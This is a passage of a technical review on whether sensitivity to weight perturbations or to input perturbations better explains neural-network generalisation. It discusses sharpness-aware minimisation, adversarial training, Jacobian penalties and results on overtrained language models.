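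### Training against each kind of perturbation

Researchers can test whether a sensitivity itself affects generalisation by changing it and measuring the test error, but the result is not conclusive. Jiang and colleagues warn that adding a penalty to the training loss can make optimisation harder, and that ordinary training may already reduce the penalised quantity, leaving little for the penalty to improve.

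Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the main intervention on the weights. At each step it computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes a second gradient there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original weights. In the original 2020 experiments, SAM reduced the error of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from about 20% to about 18%.

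SAM's improvement in generalisation may not come from flatness alone. Wen, Li and Ma found very flat networks that generalise badly, but they also found that SAM sometimes reaches a solution that generalises well even when such networks exist. SAM must then affect training in some other way.

The grokking experiments in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* intervene in the opposite direction. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. According to *An accurate flatness measure*, a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably, while manipulating neural collapse, the clustering of each class's features around one point, had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiments used relative flatness, which also describes how the loss responds to changes in a layer's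 features, so they do not show that sensitivity to the weights is what matters.

Adversarial training is the corresponding method for reducing sensitivity to the input. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images whose colour values an attacker could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network became much less sensitive to its input, with accuracy under attack rising from almost zero to about 46%. However, its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

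Milder ways of reducing input sensitivity can improve generalisation. In experiments by Novak and colleagues, data augmentation reduced both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap. Wei and Ma penalised the Jacobians of hidden layers, which also lowered the test error. With this penalty, training can accept higher sensitivity in return for a better fit, whereas adversarial training requires the correct label throughout a fixed neighbourhood of every image.

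### What each method does to the other sensitivity

In the first layer, the two kinds of training do nearly the same thing. Let $g$ now be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_1x$. For a single example, the worst change to $W_1$ of size $\rho$ moves $W_1x$ by a distance $\rho\|x\|$ in the direction of $g$. The worst change to $x$ of size $r$ moves it in the direction of $W_1W_1^\top g$. To first order, the loss rises by

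$$\rho\,\|x\|\,\|g\|\quad\text{and}\quad r\,\|W_1^\top g\|,$$

respectively. With $x=(3,4)$, $g=(2,-1)$, the diagonal matrix $W_1$ with entries $1$ and $3$, and $\rho=r=0.1$, these are $1.12$ and $0.36$. Both methods therefore penalise a large $g$. SAM has to spread its perturbation over all layers and share it among all examples in a batch, so its effect on any one image is usually weaker.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this connection. Networks trained with SAM alone were more robust to adversarial inputs than normally trained networks, and they lost no accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training increases robustness much more but reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Training against weight perturbations therefore also lowers input sensitivity, but only moderately.

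There is also evidence for the reverse effect. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers to have lower input sensitivity, the transformers also reached flatter minima.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, combined input and weight perturbations by measuring how much the loss under attack increased when they perturbed the weights of adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training often overfits, with the loss under attack eventually rising on test images while it keeps falling on training images. Networks with a flatter adversarial loss tended to be more robust on new images, and sharpness rose as overfitting set in, so stopping training early selected flatter networks. Several improved versions of adversarial training also gave flatter solutions. These results show that parameter sensitivity helps to predict generalisation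 under attack, but not that it predicts ordinary test accuracy, which adversarial training had already reduced.

### Both sensitivities on the same networks

Ma and Ying, and later Chen and colleagues, measured input and parameter sensitivity on the same trained networks, but they studied how the two are related, not which one better predicts test error. Petzka and colleagues compared relative flatness with other properties of the weights and the loss. Hahn and Rofin compared functions on bit strings.

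The large correlation studies do not answer this question because they use separate sets of networks. Novak and colleagues and Forouzesh and colleagues compared networks by how their outputs respond to changes in the input. Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues used sharpness, norms and similar quantities. A fair test would compute both the input Jacobian and a scaled measure of sharpness for the same networks, with equal training loss and one training setting changed at a time. It would report the cases where each measure fails to predict generalisation as well as its average performance.

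Such a test would also have to account for confidence, which affects both measures. Larger scores reduce the Jacobian of the class probabilities and flatten the cross-entropy loss. If both measures predict the test error, the reason may be that both depend on confidence.

### Overtrained language models

In language models, parameter sensitivity and performance can move in opposite directions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were fine-tuned on instructions, it scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks.

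To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models after different amounts of pretraining. Models pretrained for longer had a lower loss before noise was added, but the noise damaged them more. With enough noise, the models with the most pretraining ended up worse than those with less. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, caused a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that rounding the weights to fewer bits also does more harm to models pretrained on more data.

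As pretraining continues, the model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, yet it gets better at predicting new text. This is a problem for the idea that low parameter sensitivity explains generalisation.

A bound based on counting can still improve in this situation. In the bound of Finzi and colleagues, the complexity grows with the number of bits per weight and shrinks with the number of tokens per weight. Their example used 20 tokens per weight. A model with a billion weights and 3 trillion distinct tokens has 3,000. Even if its weights are so sensitive that they need 16 bits each, the complexity is only about $0.004$. With the other values from their example, the bound on the gap falls from $1.8$ to about $0.13$ nats per token. The bound can therefore tighten even as the weights become much more sensitive, because the extra data lower the complexity more than the extra bits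 raise it.
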